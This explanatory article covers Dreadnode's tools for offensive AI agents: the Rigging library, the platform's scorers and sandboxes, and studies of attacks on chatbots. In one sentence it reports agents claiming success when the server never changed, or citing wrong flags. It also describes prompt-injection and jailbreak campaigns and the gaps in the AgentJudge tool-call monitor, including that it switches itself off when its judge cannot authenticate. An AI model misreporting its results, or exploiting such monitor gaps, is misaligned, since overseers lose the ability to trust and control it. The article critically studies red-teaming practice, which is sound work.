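# Nick Landers and Dreadnode's open-source tools for building offensive AI agents

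## What is Rigging, and why did Nick Landers and Dreadnode build it?

Rigging is an open-source Python library for exchanging structured data with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that take in and produce text. Dreadnode, the company that publishes Rigging, makes software for building and testing AI agents that do offensive security, the practice of attacking systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses. Nick Landers, Dreadnode's co-founder and chief technology officer, came to AI from offensive security.

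A red team plays the attacker in an authorised test. Its members might send a company's staff a fake email, gain access to one computer, work from there towards the data the company most wants to protect, and report how they did it. AI red teaming is the same exercise with an AI system as the target.

Red teams spend much of their day running a tool, reading its output and deciding what to run next. An LLM agent does something similar. The model chooses an action, calls a tool such as a file reader, and gets the result back before choosing again. The code around the model, called the harness, runs this loop, provides the tools and memory, sets limits and determines when to stop. The model outputs prose, but the harness needs values that a program can act on, so Rigging converts the prose into those values.

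### Landers before Dreadnode

According to *Nick Landers*, a profile by the security training organisation SANS, Landers led the red team at Silent Break Security, a consultancy in Lehi, Utah, and then became vice-president of research at NetSPI, another security testing firm. He also taught a course series called "Dark Side Ops". Will Pearce, later his co-founder, worked with him at Silent Break.

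The two became known for Proof Pudding, an attack on an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019) preserves the code's description, which credits both men and their joint talk at the DerbyCon conference that year. The filter used machine learning to score incoming mail and left the scores in the email headers. An attacker could collect enough scores to train a copy of the scoring model, study the copy, and write emails likely to score well on the original. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-f9h8-wxp6-hpxv* (2022) lists the flaw as moderate in severity, and the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, links to Proofpoint's advisories on it.

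Email security products often open a suspicious attachment in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where analysts can watch what the attachment does. A red team wants its test payload to stay inactive there, because a sandbox that catches it gives the exercise away. In their next publication, *Machine Learning for Offensive Security*, Pearce, Landers and Fulda (2020) tried to recognise sandboxes from the list of running programs, which the team had until then checked by eye. They gathered 384 such lists during phishing tests and labelled 60 as sandboxes and 324 as real machines. They represented each machine by its number of processes, the number of users who owned them, and the ratio between the two.

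A decision tree reached 94.80% accuracy and a small neural network 92.71%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because 67 of the 77 machines in the tree's test set were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 87%. The tree missed three of the ten sandboxes, and Pearce and colleagues consider missing a sandbox far worse than the opposite mistake. The network's score does not match any whole number of machines out of 77 (it does match 89 out of 96, a quarter of the data), so the two-point gap between the methods may mean very little. The researchers acknowledged that the dataset was small. They also insisted that such models must work without much human oversight, since many offensive teams have no data scientists. Like Rigging, the method turns untidy output into a few typed values that code can act on, but this similarity only suggests a connection.

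In *Dreadnode*, an interview the venture firm Decibel published when it invested in the company, Pearce and Landers describe this period as a series of small experiments without a "so what" moment. They had also tried predicting an operator's next command and finding paths through networks with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's early language models GPT-1 and GPT-2 convinced them that AI would change offensive work. The answers are written as "we", and in one place the speaker is plainly Pearce, so none can safely be quoted as Landers's own words.

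The pair founded Dreadnode in 2023, according to OODA Loop's company profile, *Dreadnode*. Pearce had by then led the AI red team at the chipmaker NVIDIA. The company raised $14 million in early 2025. SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems* lists among the investors Decibel, Next Frontier Capital, Sands Capital, Indie VC and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. OODA Loop names Decibel as the lead investor and adds Aviso Ventures and the entrepreneur Jon Oringer. Dreadnode's customers include enterprises, governments and AI developers. It therefore earns money when organisations decide that they need offensive AI, and a free library can bring developers towards its paid products. This commercial interest matters when judging its general statements about the field, but it hardly affects a description of how a parser works.

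### The case for types

Ordinary software depends on types. A type fixes what kind of value a piece of code may receive or return, such as a whole number or a list of file names. Programmers can join thousands of small functions together because each one's inputs and outputs have a known form. A language model's answers can vary in form. If asked twice how serious a bug is, a model may return "fairly serious" the first time and "I'd put this at a 3, although it depends" the second. A person can work with either answer, but a program that expects a number from 1 to 5 can't use either one as it stands.

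In response, Dreadnode's *Principles* argues that developers let text shape the whole design because models take in and produce text. They build chatbots, then struggle to connect them to software with fixed interfaces. Dreadnode observes that a model is close to a mathematical function, since the same input gives the same output apart from small rounding effects, but developers deliberately add randomness to get varied and novel replies. The goal is therefore a consistent interface, in which the content varies but the form does not, rather than identical answers. On this view, the prompt and the reply are only a temporary text encoding of structured inputs and outputs, and the types of those inputs and outputs let developers combine models with other code.

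The argument is sound, but it isn't specific to attacks. A company that sorts invoices with a language model has the same problem. The problem may be worse for a security agent, since one unreadable reply can derail a long run of tool calls. Dreadnode also writes that few libraries share its opinion about types, but that claim is harder to defend now. Pydantic AI, an agent framework described by the programming education site freeCodeCamp, also turns typed Python classes into requests in the model provider's own format.

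*Principles* is unsigned, so its reasoning can be credited to Dreadnode but not to Landers personally. Hyrum Anderson interviewed him alone for Robust Intelligence's *AI Security Interview Series* about how to defend AI systems. A simpler motive for the library is that Dreadnode used it daily in its own work, according to *Rigging*, the company's description of version 1.0.0.

### How a Rigging program runs

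A program starts with a generator, the object that represents a model. The developer specifies it with a connection string, a single line of text such as `litellm!gpt-3.5-turbo,temperature=0.5`, an example from Dreadnode's documentation. The part before the exclamation mark selects the provider, the middle selects the model, and the rest sets parameters, here the amount of randomness in the output. LiteLLM, the default provider, is a separate library that reaches many companies' models through one interface. A developer can therefore change models by editing the string. A generator doesn't have to contain a model, so a developer can test the rest of a program cheaply with one that returns fixed text.

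Calling the generator's `chat` method creates a chat pipeline, which holds the messages and settings. Nothing goes to the model until the developer calls `run`. Before then, the developer can attach tools and parsing rules, or fork the pipeline to try two wordings from the same starting point. `run` returns a chat object containing all the input and output messages.

To get data back from the model, the developer defines a Python class that lists the fields and their types. Rigging relies on Pydantic, a library that checks data against such classes. In freeCodeCamp's example, a class requires an amount above zero. Pydantic converts the text "2.50" into the number 2.5 and rejects -1 with an error that identifies the field. Rigging expresses the class as XML, a format that marks off text with named opening and closing tags, and the prompt asks the model to put its answer between those tags.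 The parser ignores everything outside them, so the model can reason at length before answering. Dreadnode chose tags over JSON, the more common data format, for mixing structured content into free text.

Dreadnode's *Writing Models* acknowledges that models' replies often contain "broken" XML and lists a more forgiving parser as unfinished work. For now, the workaround is to use a class with a single field, which Rigging handles less strictly.

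Dreadnode's *Prompt Functions* describes a shorter way to write all this. A developer can define a Python function with typed inputs, a typed output and a one-sentence description, but no working code inside. Rigging builds a prompt that starts with the description, then adds any inputs the description does not already mention and an instruction to produce the output in the right tags. The developer can print the finished prompt before sending it, which helps when a model misreads the task.

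Rigging applies the same idea in reverse to tools. The developer passes in an ordinary Python function, and Rigging derives a description from its type hints and documentation. Some model providers accept such descriptions directly. For models without that support, Rigging writes the description into the prompt, along with the tags the model should use to request a call. Rigging then parses the request, checks the arguments with Pydantic, runs the function and sends the result back as a new message. This cycle, which is already a basic LLM agent, repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool or the program reaches a depth limit. The tools can also run on another server, which Rigging reaches through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, or through Dreadnode's own Robopages.

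If a tool fails, the error passes to the calling code by default and may end the run. A developer can instead turn the error into a message for the model, so the model can try something else.

### A worked example

Suppose a program asks a model to review a short settings file and report the main weakness, with a file name and a severity from 1 to 5. In Rigging's current version the code might look like this:

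```python
import rigging as rg
from pydantic import conint

class Finding(rg.Model):
    file: str = rg.element()
    severity: conint(ge=1, le=5) = rg.element()

snippet = "File: settings.py\nDEBUG = True"

pipeline = (
    rg.get_generator("provider/model-name")
    .chat(f"Report the main weakness in this code. "
          f"Use this form: {Finding.xml_example()}\n\n{snippet}")
    .until_parsed_as(Finding, max_depth=3)
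)
chat = await pipeline.run()
finding = chat.last.parse(Finding)
```

A valid reply could be:

```xml
The debug switch is on, so visitors might see internal errors.
<finding>
  <file>settings.py</file>
  <severity>2</severity>
</finding>
```

Rigging skips the opening sentence, finds the tags and builds a `Finding` object. Pydantic converts the severity from text to the number 2. The program can then sort findings by severity or open a ticket for anything above 3 without interpreting any more prose.

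Now suppose the model returns this:

```xml
<finding>
  <file>settings.py</file>
  <severity>fairly high</severity>
</finding>
```

The tags are fine, but "fairly high" is not a whole number, so validation fails. A severity of 7 would also fail, because the class allows at most 5. Because the code calls `until_parsed_as`, Rigging checks each reply and asks the model for another if the check fails. Dreadnode's *Callbacks and Mapping* explains that in version 2, a developer could have Rigging send the validation error to the model as feedback. Version 3 dropped that setting and made recovery automatic within the depth limit.

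If the retries run out, Rigging raises a `MaxDepthError`, and the program stops unless the developer has planned for it. One option is to accept the chat, marked as failed, and deal with it later. Dreadnode says frequent errors of this kind usually mean the prompt explains too little or the class is too complicated.

Dreadnode has since come to prefer tool calling as the main way to get structured data out of models, reporting "much more success" with it in the notes on moving to version 3. This weakens the case for parsing tagged text, at least with models that support tools natively. Types are still useful because a tool's arguments go through the same Pydantic checks.

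### What a valid type leaves open

*Writing Models* contains a line in the voice of a satisfied developer: if the parsing succeeds, "I'm now safe to use this data inside my code." This is true in the narrow sense that the program won't crash because it expected a number and got a sentence, but the finding may still be wrong.

The debug switch in the valid reply above may be harmless because another file turns it off before the site goes live. The model could also have returned `login.py` with a severity of 5, and Rigging would have accepted it even though no such file exists in the example, because the `file` field accepts any text. A developer can and should add a check that the file exists, but no type can establish that the weakness is real, so a person or a program has to test it.

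A worse flaw in the example class is that it has no way to report that the code is fine. A model that finds nothing wrong can either break the format, in which case Rigging retries, or report a weakness that isn't there. Retrying until the reply parses therefore favors replies that report a problem, whether or not there is one. Defining a separate type for "no finding" fixes this.

The parser can also cause a smaller problem because its `parse` method returns the first matching object that passes validation. If a model drafts a finding, reconsiders and then writes a corrected one, the program receives the draft.

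Much of the difficulty in security work is that a model's output can be valid without being true. In XBOW's podcast *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, the central problem is separating real exploits from convincing hallucinations. XBOW sells AI penetration testing, so it has an interest in stressing this problem, but the point hardly depends on its word. Mistakes can also do more harm once an agent acts on its output. One of Dreadnode's sample classes describes a web request, with fields for the method, path, headers and body. A request can match all of those types and still go to a system that the red team has no permission to touch. The harness around Rigging has to enforce limits of that kind.

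### From one reply to hundreds

A reviewer that works on only one file is of little use, so Rigging has functions for running a pipeline many times. One repeats the same prompt, another works through a list of inputs or settings, and a third sends the same task to several models. Dreadnode's *Iterating and Batching* includes a small test of the third function that prompts several models for the capital of France and marks each answer as correct or not. The marking function is a simple version of a scorer, a function that turns an agent's output or actions into a grade.

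When running a batch, a developer can tell Rigging to skip replies that never parse and return only the successful ones. This is convenient for producing data but risky when measuring a model. If 100 files go in and 88 findings come out, the 12 missing files may well be the difficult ones, and an accuracy figure based on the other 88 would be too high. Rigging can also keep failed chats in the results, which avoids this problem.

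To find out why a run went wrong, a developer needs a trace, a step-by-step record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Rigging produces one through Logfire, an optional logging library. According to Dreadnode's *Tracing*, the record covers the inputs and results of tools and prompt functions, and each finished chat. Dreadnode left out the raw traffic between the program and the model provider, and recommends adding a separate tracing tool for LiteLLM to capture it. Without that tool, a developer investigating a strange reply may not see exactly what the provider received.

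### Licence and upkeep

Dreadnode created Rigging's public repository on 29 January 2024 and released the code under the MIT licence, according to a 2024 record on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice. The library has a modest following. Its repository had 92 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in May 2024, and SourcePulse's *rigging by dreadnode* listed 411 two years later.

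Dreadnode published the latest version, 3.3.5, on 14 November 2025, and it was still the newest release a year later. The library may already do what the company needs, so the gap does not prove that Dreadnode has abandoned it. Some of the documentation is out of date. The sample code for batching still uses retry settings that version 3 removed or disabled, so newcomers who copy it will have problems.

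Dreadnode's commercial platform, a later system for building and scoring security agents, has developed much faster. Dreadnode promises weekly updates in its *Release Notes* (2026), and the entry for 22 October 2026 lists six new features, two improvements and seven fixes.

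## How does the Dreadnode platform run and score security agents?

The Dreadnode platform runs an agent against a prepared target on isolated computers, records each step, and then checks whether the agent reached its goal. Rigging handles the exchange with the model. The platform supports the work before and after that exchange, from packaging an agent to comparing its results with another version's.

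### From Strikes to version 2

In 2025 Dreadnode called the platform Strikes. Developers wrote code for it with a software development kit (SDK), a Python package named `dreadnode`. The SDK's public repository included an example that imports both the SDK and Rigging (Dreadnode, 2025). In it, Rigging prompts a model to look for weaknesses in a program, and the SDK logs the inputs and outputs and scores each finding. Dreadnode also built its example agents on both libraries.

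The scorer in that example gives 1.0 to a finding that the model labels "critical", 0.8 to one it labels "high" and 0.2 to anything else. A model could score 1.0 on every finding by labelling them all critical. The example only demonstrates syntax, but its scorer, like typed output, doesn't check whether the label is correct.

Version 2.0 of the SDK defines agents, tools and hooks itself. In Dreadnode's accompanying examples, a developer names a model, lists the tools the agent may call and writes a function whose description serves as the agent's instructions. A hook is a function that runs when something happens in the agent's loop and can end the run or let it continue. Dreadnode's *SDK Overview* keeps Rigging's word "generator" for the layer that makes single model calls. The agent layer adds the loop, the tools and the record of steps.

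Developers no longer need Rigging to write an agent for version 2. The examples in Dreadnode's October 2026 documentation import messages and model settings from the SDK's own `dreadnode.generators` module. The SDK could still install Rigging as an indirect dependency, which the import lines wouldn't show. It seems more likely that Dreadnode moved Rigging's functions into the SDK, which would also help explain the long gap in Rigging's releases.

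### One run from start to finish

Dreadnode's *Evaluations* offers two ways to test whether an agent can, for example, break into a deliberately weak website. A local evaluation runs in the developer's own Python process and suits early work, while a hosted evaluation runs on the platform.

For a hosted evaluation, the developer picks a task, a model and usually a capability. A task consists of a target, an instruction and a rule for deciding success. A capability, in Dreadnode's terms, is an installable bundle of agents, tools and instructions for one kind of security work. The `web-security` capability, for example, contains a penetration-testing agent, a browser that runs without a window and more than 70 "skills", which are written guides to particular techniques. Unless the developer pins a version, the platform uses the highest one available when the run starts, according to Dreadnode's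 *Running evaluations*. The same command could therefore test a different agent a month later, so a reliable comparison needs a pinned version.

The platform then starts two sandboxes, one for the agent and one for the target. They share no files, so the agent has to attack the target over the network. The agent calls tools and reads the results until it finishes or runs out of steps or time. The platform saves the transcript as the agent works, so the developer can read it before the run ends.

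Once the agent stops, the platform applies the task's rule and deletes the sandboxes. Dreadnode records each attempt as passed, failed, timed out, cancelled or ended by an infrastructure error. An infrastructure error means the platform failed, so it shouldn't count as evidence about the agent.

A real penetration test has no such rule, since nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a client's website. The agent reports "leads" (suspicions with partial evidence), and Dreadnode advises the user to ask it for the exact request and response that prove each one. If the agent can't produce them, the finding remains a lead.

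### How an exact check can go wrong

The simplest rule uses a flag, a hidden string that the agent can obtain only by solving the task. The agent writes the string to a file, and the platform compares it with the right answer. When a task has no single right answer, a script can inspect the target or the agent's files. Dreadnode's *Verification* explains that neither method relies on the transcript because agents often report success when the server never changed, or say they have found a flag and then write down the wrong value.

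This is the right principle, but two of the sample scripts on the same page don't follow it. One script carries out a login attack itself and passes if the website returns a session cookie. The website is vulnerable by design, so the script would pass even if the agent had done nothing. The other reads a file that the agent wrote and passes if a field called `solved` is true, so it relies on the agent's own report of success. Dreadnode advises elsewhere on the page that scripts should check state and not create it. Task authors should run each check once without an agent to make sure that it fails.

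Exact checks can also reject good work, such as when an agent finds the flag but saves it in the wrong place. Matching words in a report is even riskier. One sample scorer for Dreadnode's version 2.0 accepts reports that contain "vulnerability" and do not contain "error". It would accept "no vulnerability found" and reject a correct report that quotes an error message.

### Tool calls and model judges

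In AI red teaming, the target may itself be an agent, and the attacker tries to make it misuse a tool, for instance by sending a private file to an outside address. On 22 October 2026, Dreadnode added a scorer that checks for a specific tool call with the name and arguments the attacker wanted. This is better evidence than the target's prose, because a model can write that it has sent a file without sending anything.

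A recorded tool call doesn't prove harm, since the call may fail after the agent issues it. The scorer can also miss an agent that does the same damage with a different tool. Until a fix on 24 September, several scorers missed tool calls from agents that did not use OpenAI's format, which made those agents look safer than they were.

A second model can judge what can't be checked mechanically, such as whether a chain of reasoning was sound, by reading the transcript and grading it against a written rubric. *Verification* restricts this method to training, where a score of 0.5 counts as a pass by default. But judges have also been used in evaluations. In August 2026, Dreadnode fixed an evaluation bug that marked successful runs as failures when a check combined a flag with a judge.

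A judge relies on the transcript, which *Verification* warns against, so a confident but false account can mislead it. In Dreadnode's command-line tool for AI red teaming, the model under test also writes the attacks and judges whether they worked by default. If that model doesn't recognise a certain kind of harmful answer, it may both give the answer and mark it as harmless, so it is better to use a different model as the judge.

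### The corrections of October 2026

Scoring faults have affected grades on the platform. Dreadnode summarises an AI red-teaming campaign by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, and gives each finding a severity. In its notes for 15 October 2026, Dreadnode reported that ATLAS, an attack on multi-agent systems, had recorded critical findings when the target had only produced text and the campaign's success rate was zero. The severity grade now requires evidence that a privileged tool ran.

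Dreadnode also fixed how it rates the severity of attacks that chain several tool calls. The software searches through many versions of such an attack, and it used to base severity on the best score it found, which was partly luck because the scores are noisy. Dreadnode now replays the attack and grades the replay, so a success that doesn't happen again no longer produces a critical finding.

The same notes describe an error in the opposite direction. Because of an authentication fault, attacks on agents that the platform had set up got only empty responses, and the success rate came out as 0%. This error may be the more dangerous one, because a customer could have taken the figure as a sign of a secure system. A week later, Dreadnode fixed a separate fault that had let some attack scripts record failed runs as successful.

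Dreadnode deserves credit for publishing these corrections, but it did not say how many findings they affected. Organisations that rely on agent red-teaming results from before mid-October should run those tests again.

### What a 60% pass rate can hide

Even with perfect scorers, an average can mislead. Suppose two agents each attempt three tasks five times and pass nine of the 15 attempts.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Overall |
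|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% |
| Agent 2 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Agent 1 is dependable on two tasks but never solves the third, while Agent 2 solves every task some of the time. If task C represents the weakness a company worries about most, Agent 1 is useless against it, despite its 60% overall rate. A buyer should therefore read the results for each task first. Dreadnode reports these alongside the overall rate, and its comparison command shows them for two runs.

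Repeated attempts matter because a model's choices vary from run to run. If Agent 2's true chance of solving each task is 60% and it tries each once, it will solve all three about 22% of the time (0.6³) and none about 6% of the time (0.4³), so one round of testing could make it look perfect or hopeless. Given five tries at a particular task, it would solve it at least once about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). That is good enough for a red team that needs one way in, but a company that wants the same check to work every night would still see it fail on 40% of nights.

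Agent 1's five failures don't prove that it can't solve task C. An agent that solves the task one time in five would still fail all five attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

The pass rate also depends on how errors are counted. If three of Agent 1's six failures were infrastructure errors, its pass rate on the remaining attempts would be nine out of 12, or 75%. Dreadnode's retry command reruns these errors, but it also reruns ordinary failures. If the new result replaces the old one, an agent with a 60% chance of passing each attempt will appear to pass 84% of the time after one round of retries. Dreadnode refuses to rerun attempts whose judge failed, because a new run would be a different sample. The same reasoning applies to ordinary failures, so a fair benchmark should not rerun them either.

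### Limits on a running agent

The strongest limits on an agent are enforced outside the model. When an agent runs on the platform, sandboxes keep its commands off the developer's own computer. A task can also list the outside addresses that its sandboxes may reach. A single run can add addresses to this list, within the bounds of the deployment, but cannot remove any. If neither the task nor the run lists any addresses, the sandbox apparently has access to the open internet. On 3 September 2026, Dreadnode fixed faults that had stopped these network limits from taking proper effect on real deployments.

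Step budgets are another hard limit. Since September, unattended runs stop after 100 steps by default, and evaluations also have a time limit. A step budget caps the cost of a run and stops endless loops, but it doesn't prevent an agent from deleting a database in a single step.

Other controls check each tool call before it runs. A policy can hold a call until a person approves or rejects it, and since 24 September the web chat has shown that person the full arguments and the reason for the hold. Dreadnode's *AgentJudge* describes an automated version, in which a second model checks the proposed call against the user's rules, then allows it, denies it or refers it to the user. The strictest ready-made rules allow only reconnaissance, and the loosest allow almost everything short of destruction and disruption. The judge isn't normally given the output of earlier tools, because a hostile website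 could plant text there to influence its decision.

AgentJudge can block an agent's tool calls, but it misses some violations. In tests on about 5,000 expert-labelled tool calls, the model that Dreadnode recommends for general use caught 87% of violations. The published figures imply that about half of the calls it flagged were legitimate. By default, the agent can try another approach after a denial, so it may get several chances. If an agent attempts five forbidden calls and the judge's mistakes are independent, at least one call gets through about half the time.

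AgentJudge also has a worrying gap. If its judge model can't authenticate, AgentJudge switches itself off for the rest of the session and lets every later call through unchecked, even when the user has chosen to block on errors. Most other judge model errors end the agent's turn, which is the safe choice. Switching off is meant to avoid an endless loop of retries, but stopping the agent would also avoid the loop. Users also have to turn AgentJudge on, and the platform has an autonomous mode without it.

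Dreadnode's *Overview* says the web agent can run against "any target you're authorized to test". In the quickstart, the user types a target and presses Enter, with no step that requires proof of ownership or a signed agreement. AgentJudge can restrict an agent to a list of addresses, but the user writes that list. AgentJudge therefore helps a careful tester control the agent but does not check whether the tester has the right to attack the target, which remains a matter of terms and law.

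### What is open and what Dreadnode sells

Rigging's MIT licence does not cover the rest of Dreadnode's software, and the SDK's licensing is less clear. Dreadnode built version 1.0.1 of the SDK from a public repository, for which Ecosyste.ms listed no licence in June 2025. By version 2.0.30, in 2026, the company was building the package from a private repository, so outsiders can't follow its development. Anyone can still download that version's source code from the Python Package Index, the main public store of Python software. The package's page names no licence but refers readers to a `LICENSE` file, which developers have to check to see whether they may reuse the code.

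Ecosyste.ms lists the licence for the public repository of Dreadnode's *Example Agents* (2025) as "other", so users can't assume MIT terms there either. The collection includes an agent for capture-the-flag challenges, which it solves by retrieving a flag. It runs commands on an isolated network until the flag appears in the output, it gives up or it reaches its step limit.

In May 2026 Dreadnode opened a repository with the source code of the capabilities it publishes. Each capability declares its own licence, so no single licence covers the whole repository. Dreadnode (2026) publishes the code for reference and generally doesn't accept new capabilities from outsiders. It scans every skill for risks such as data theft and hidden instructions, and automatically rejects any with serious findings. Users can install a capability from this source and edit it, but they need a Dreadnode runtime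 to load it.

Developers can read and adapt many of the agents for free, but Dreadnode charges for the full system that runs them at scale and compares their scores. On the hosted platform, customers spend credits on model use and sandbox time, except enterprise customers, who have separate arrangements. To run the platform on their own machines, customers need an Enterprise licence, which gives them access to the private registries that hold the software.

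## What have security researchers done with these tools?

Security researchers have used Dreadnode's tools to attack practice chatbots, measure how well language models can break other AI systems, and improve agents that defend a network. Most of the published work comes from Dreadnode's own staff. Outsiders have mainly used Crucible, the company's free public site with challenges for practicing attacks on AI systems.

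### Who uses the tools

In a walk-through for the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, Ads Dawson built a small Rigging agent that attacks "pieceofcake", one of Crucible's warm-up challenges. The target is a chatbot that holds a secret flag. A second model writes a message meant to extract the flag, and Rigging turns that message into a typed request. The program sends the request, notes whether the approach made progress, searches the reply for text that looks like a flag, and submits any it finds to Crucible for checking. Dawson kept this step separate from the attacking model so that the model's output alone can't count as success.

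The agent got the flag, but so did 95% of the people who tried this challenge. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) lists Dawson as a member of Dreadnode's staff, so this isn't an example of outside use.

One of Dreadnode's public example agents takes apart programs compiled for Microsoft's .NET platform. Such examples show what developers can build, but not that anyone outside the company relies on them. Rigging's GitHub stars also indicate interest more than use.

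There is much better evidence that people use Crucible. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,674 users on Crucible's language-model challenges alone, and competitions at Black Hat and GovTech Singapore used the site in 2024. But anyone can attack a Crucible challenge through a web page, without Rigging, so Crucible's popularity is weak evidence of how many people use Rigging.

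### Scripts against people on Crucible

Mulla's team of seven Dreadnode employees, including Landers, analysed 400 days of Crucible's logs, up to March 2025. The logs contain 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who typed every message by hand.

These rates measure whether a user ever solved a challenge. Only about 2% of individual messages succeeded. Each pairing of one user with one challenge counts once, and 347 of the roughly 6,600 pairs (5.2%) involved automation. Mulla and colleagues sometimes describe the 5.2% as the share of users who automated, but it matches the share of pairs.

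One automated session kept trying after 613 failures and got protected data out of a chatbot on the next attempt. A person working by hand got a flag from a different chatbot in only 12 messages by disguising the request as a guessing game.

Users chose their own methods, so the gap of 22 percentage points doesn't show that automation caused the extra successes. People who write a script for a puzzle are probably better programmers than average and more determined to solve it. Someone who types three messages and leaves counts as a manual failure, and many users were casual visitors. The median user sent 18 messages, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, since users have more reason to write a script after failing to solve a challenge by hand. In 187 of the 347 automated pairs, the user also worked by hand, and those pairs had a lower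 success rate (63.1%) than the purely automated ones (76.9%).

The choice of challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap. By a rough calculation from the published rates, manual users would have solved about 48% if they had kept their own success rate on each challenge but faced the same mix as the automators. The main remaining explanations are skill, persistence and automation itself. To separate them, researchers would have to assign users at random to work with or without a script and give everyone the same amount of time.

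Some of the supporting figures are also unreliable. The researchers used two language models to help decide which sessions were automated, and one flagged 580 sessions while the other flagged 881. They also reported an average of 472.5 messages per automated session, which across 868 automated sessions would total about 410,000 messages, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset.

### AIRTBench

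AIRTBench replaces Crucible's human users with agents. Landers is the third of its four authors. According to Dreadnode's *Do LLM Agents Have AI Red Team Capabilities?* (2025), Rigging handled communication with the models, and the Strikes SDK recorded and scored the runs.

Dawson and colleagues tested 12 models on 70 challenges. Each agent received the same description and starter code as a human user, along with a Python environment in an isolated container with internet access. The model wrote code, and the harness ran it and returned the result, until the agent submitted the right flag or had taken 100 steps. Most models attempted each challenge ten times, but GPT-4.5 averaged about five attempts because OpenAI withdrew it during the study.

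| Model | Challenges solved at least once, of 70 | Share of all runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 36.9% |
| o3-mini | 33 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 | 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 1.0% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 2 | 0.6% |
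| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.0% |

Across all models, agents succeeded in 31.7% of runs on easy challenges, 10.7% on medium ones and 1.8% on hard ones. They did best at prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, and much worse at exploiting the systems around a model.

These scores are now out of date. Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that by July 2026 newer models were rapidly outpacing hacking tests built on staged, isolated tasks. David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that Armadin's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, but that the field was still very far from measuring what they could do in a real environment. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, that the AI of April 2026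 opened offensive work to far more people than the models of 2025 had. Anyone who reruns AIRTBench today also has to account for published solutions, such as Dawson's walk-through.

AIRTBench claims that agents were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. On one called "turtle", Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 8.9 minutes, while the people who succeeded took an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days, though nobody worked on it for all of that time. AIRTBench appears to measure human times as the Crucible study does, from a user's first submission to the correct one, including nights, weekends and weeks spent on something else.

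The agents' times also leave out failed runs, and Claude solved turtle in only one run out of ten. A few users came back to a challenge months later, which inflates the average human times. The median manual solve in the Crucible study took 1.5 minutes, similar to the agents' times on the easier challenges. Agents may well be faster than people, but these figures can't show by how much.

### The 85% success rate against Llama Scout

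*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that sets up AI red-teaming campaigns for the user. The user says in plain English what to test, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, writes a script with the Dreadnode SDK, runs it and sorts the results by severity.

In the paper's case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, a model Meta released in 2025. It pursued 68 goals, each to get the model to produce harmful or biased content, and ran 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials. The reported attack success rate was about 85%.

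The 85% figure matches 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. But Dheekonda and colleagues also sort the attacks by outcome, counting 401 full jailbreaks (in which the model did what the attacker wanted), 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. Full and partial successes total 421, so at least 152 of the 573 findings must have been refusals. Exactly 152 findings have a severity of "low", which is probably not a coincidence. The success rate is 59.5% counting only full jailbreaks and 62.5% including partial successes. Both rates are still poor results for Llama Scout, but they are well below 85%.

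The success rates for the three attack methods, 100%, 100% and 96%, are also hard to interpret. They can't average to 85%, so they must measure something else, perhaps whether a method ever achieved a given goal. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and graded the answers. The platform lets people correct its grades, but the researchers report no comparison between Kimi's grades and those of human reviewers.

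They also write that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours. The Llama Scout campaign took about three hours, but they did not time anyone doing the same job by other means. The "weeks" figure comes from their description of how red teams usually work. They acknowledge that a full assessment would take days, based on the company's internal experience, and that they never formally compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

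The agent could plausibly save time, since writing and connecting attack scripts by hand is slow. To measure the saving, two equally skilled teams could test the same model for the same goals, one with the agent and one with existing libraries. Each team would be timed until a person had checked its report, because checking could easily take longer than the attacks. At two minutes each, reviewing the 573 findings would take about 19 hours.

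### Grading an agent's conduct

A success rate also doesn't measure how an agent behaved while pursuing its goal. A penetration tester who takes control of a network but attacks an account the client had put off limits has done the job badly, even though a record of captured flags wouldn't show the violation.

In *PentestJudge* (2025), Caldwell, Harley and three colleagues, including Pearce but not Landers, tried to get language models to grade this kind of conduct. The team ran a penetration-testing agent based on GPT-4.1 in the Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a deliberately weak practice network of five Windows machines. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. The agent had to gain administrator rights over part of the network, which took 138 tool calls on average.

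Experienced penetration testers helped write a tree-shaped rubric that divides a good test into objectives, operational security (how quietly the agent worked) and tradecraft (how thorough and adaptable it was). Each branch divides further until it ends in yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent stayed away from a particular machine. A judge model answers one question at a time by searching the agent's trace. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. For example, a branch scores two thirds if the agent meets an objective with a weight of 2 but fails a stealth requirement with a weight of 1.

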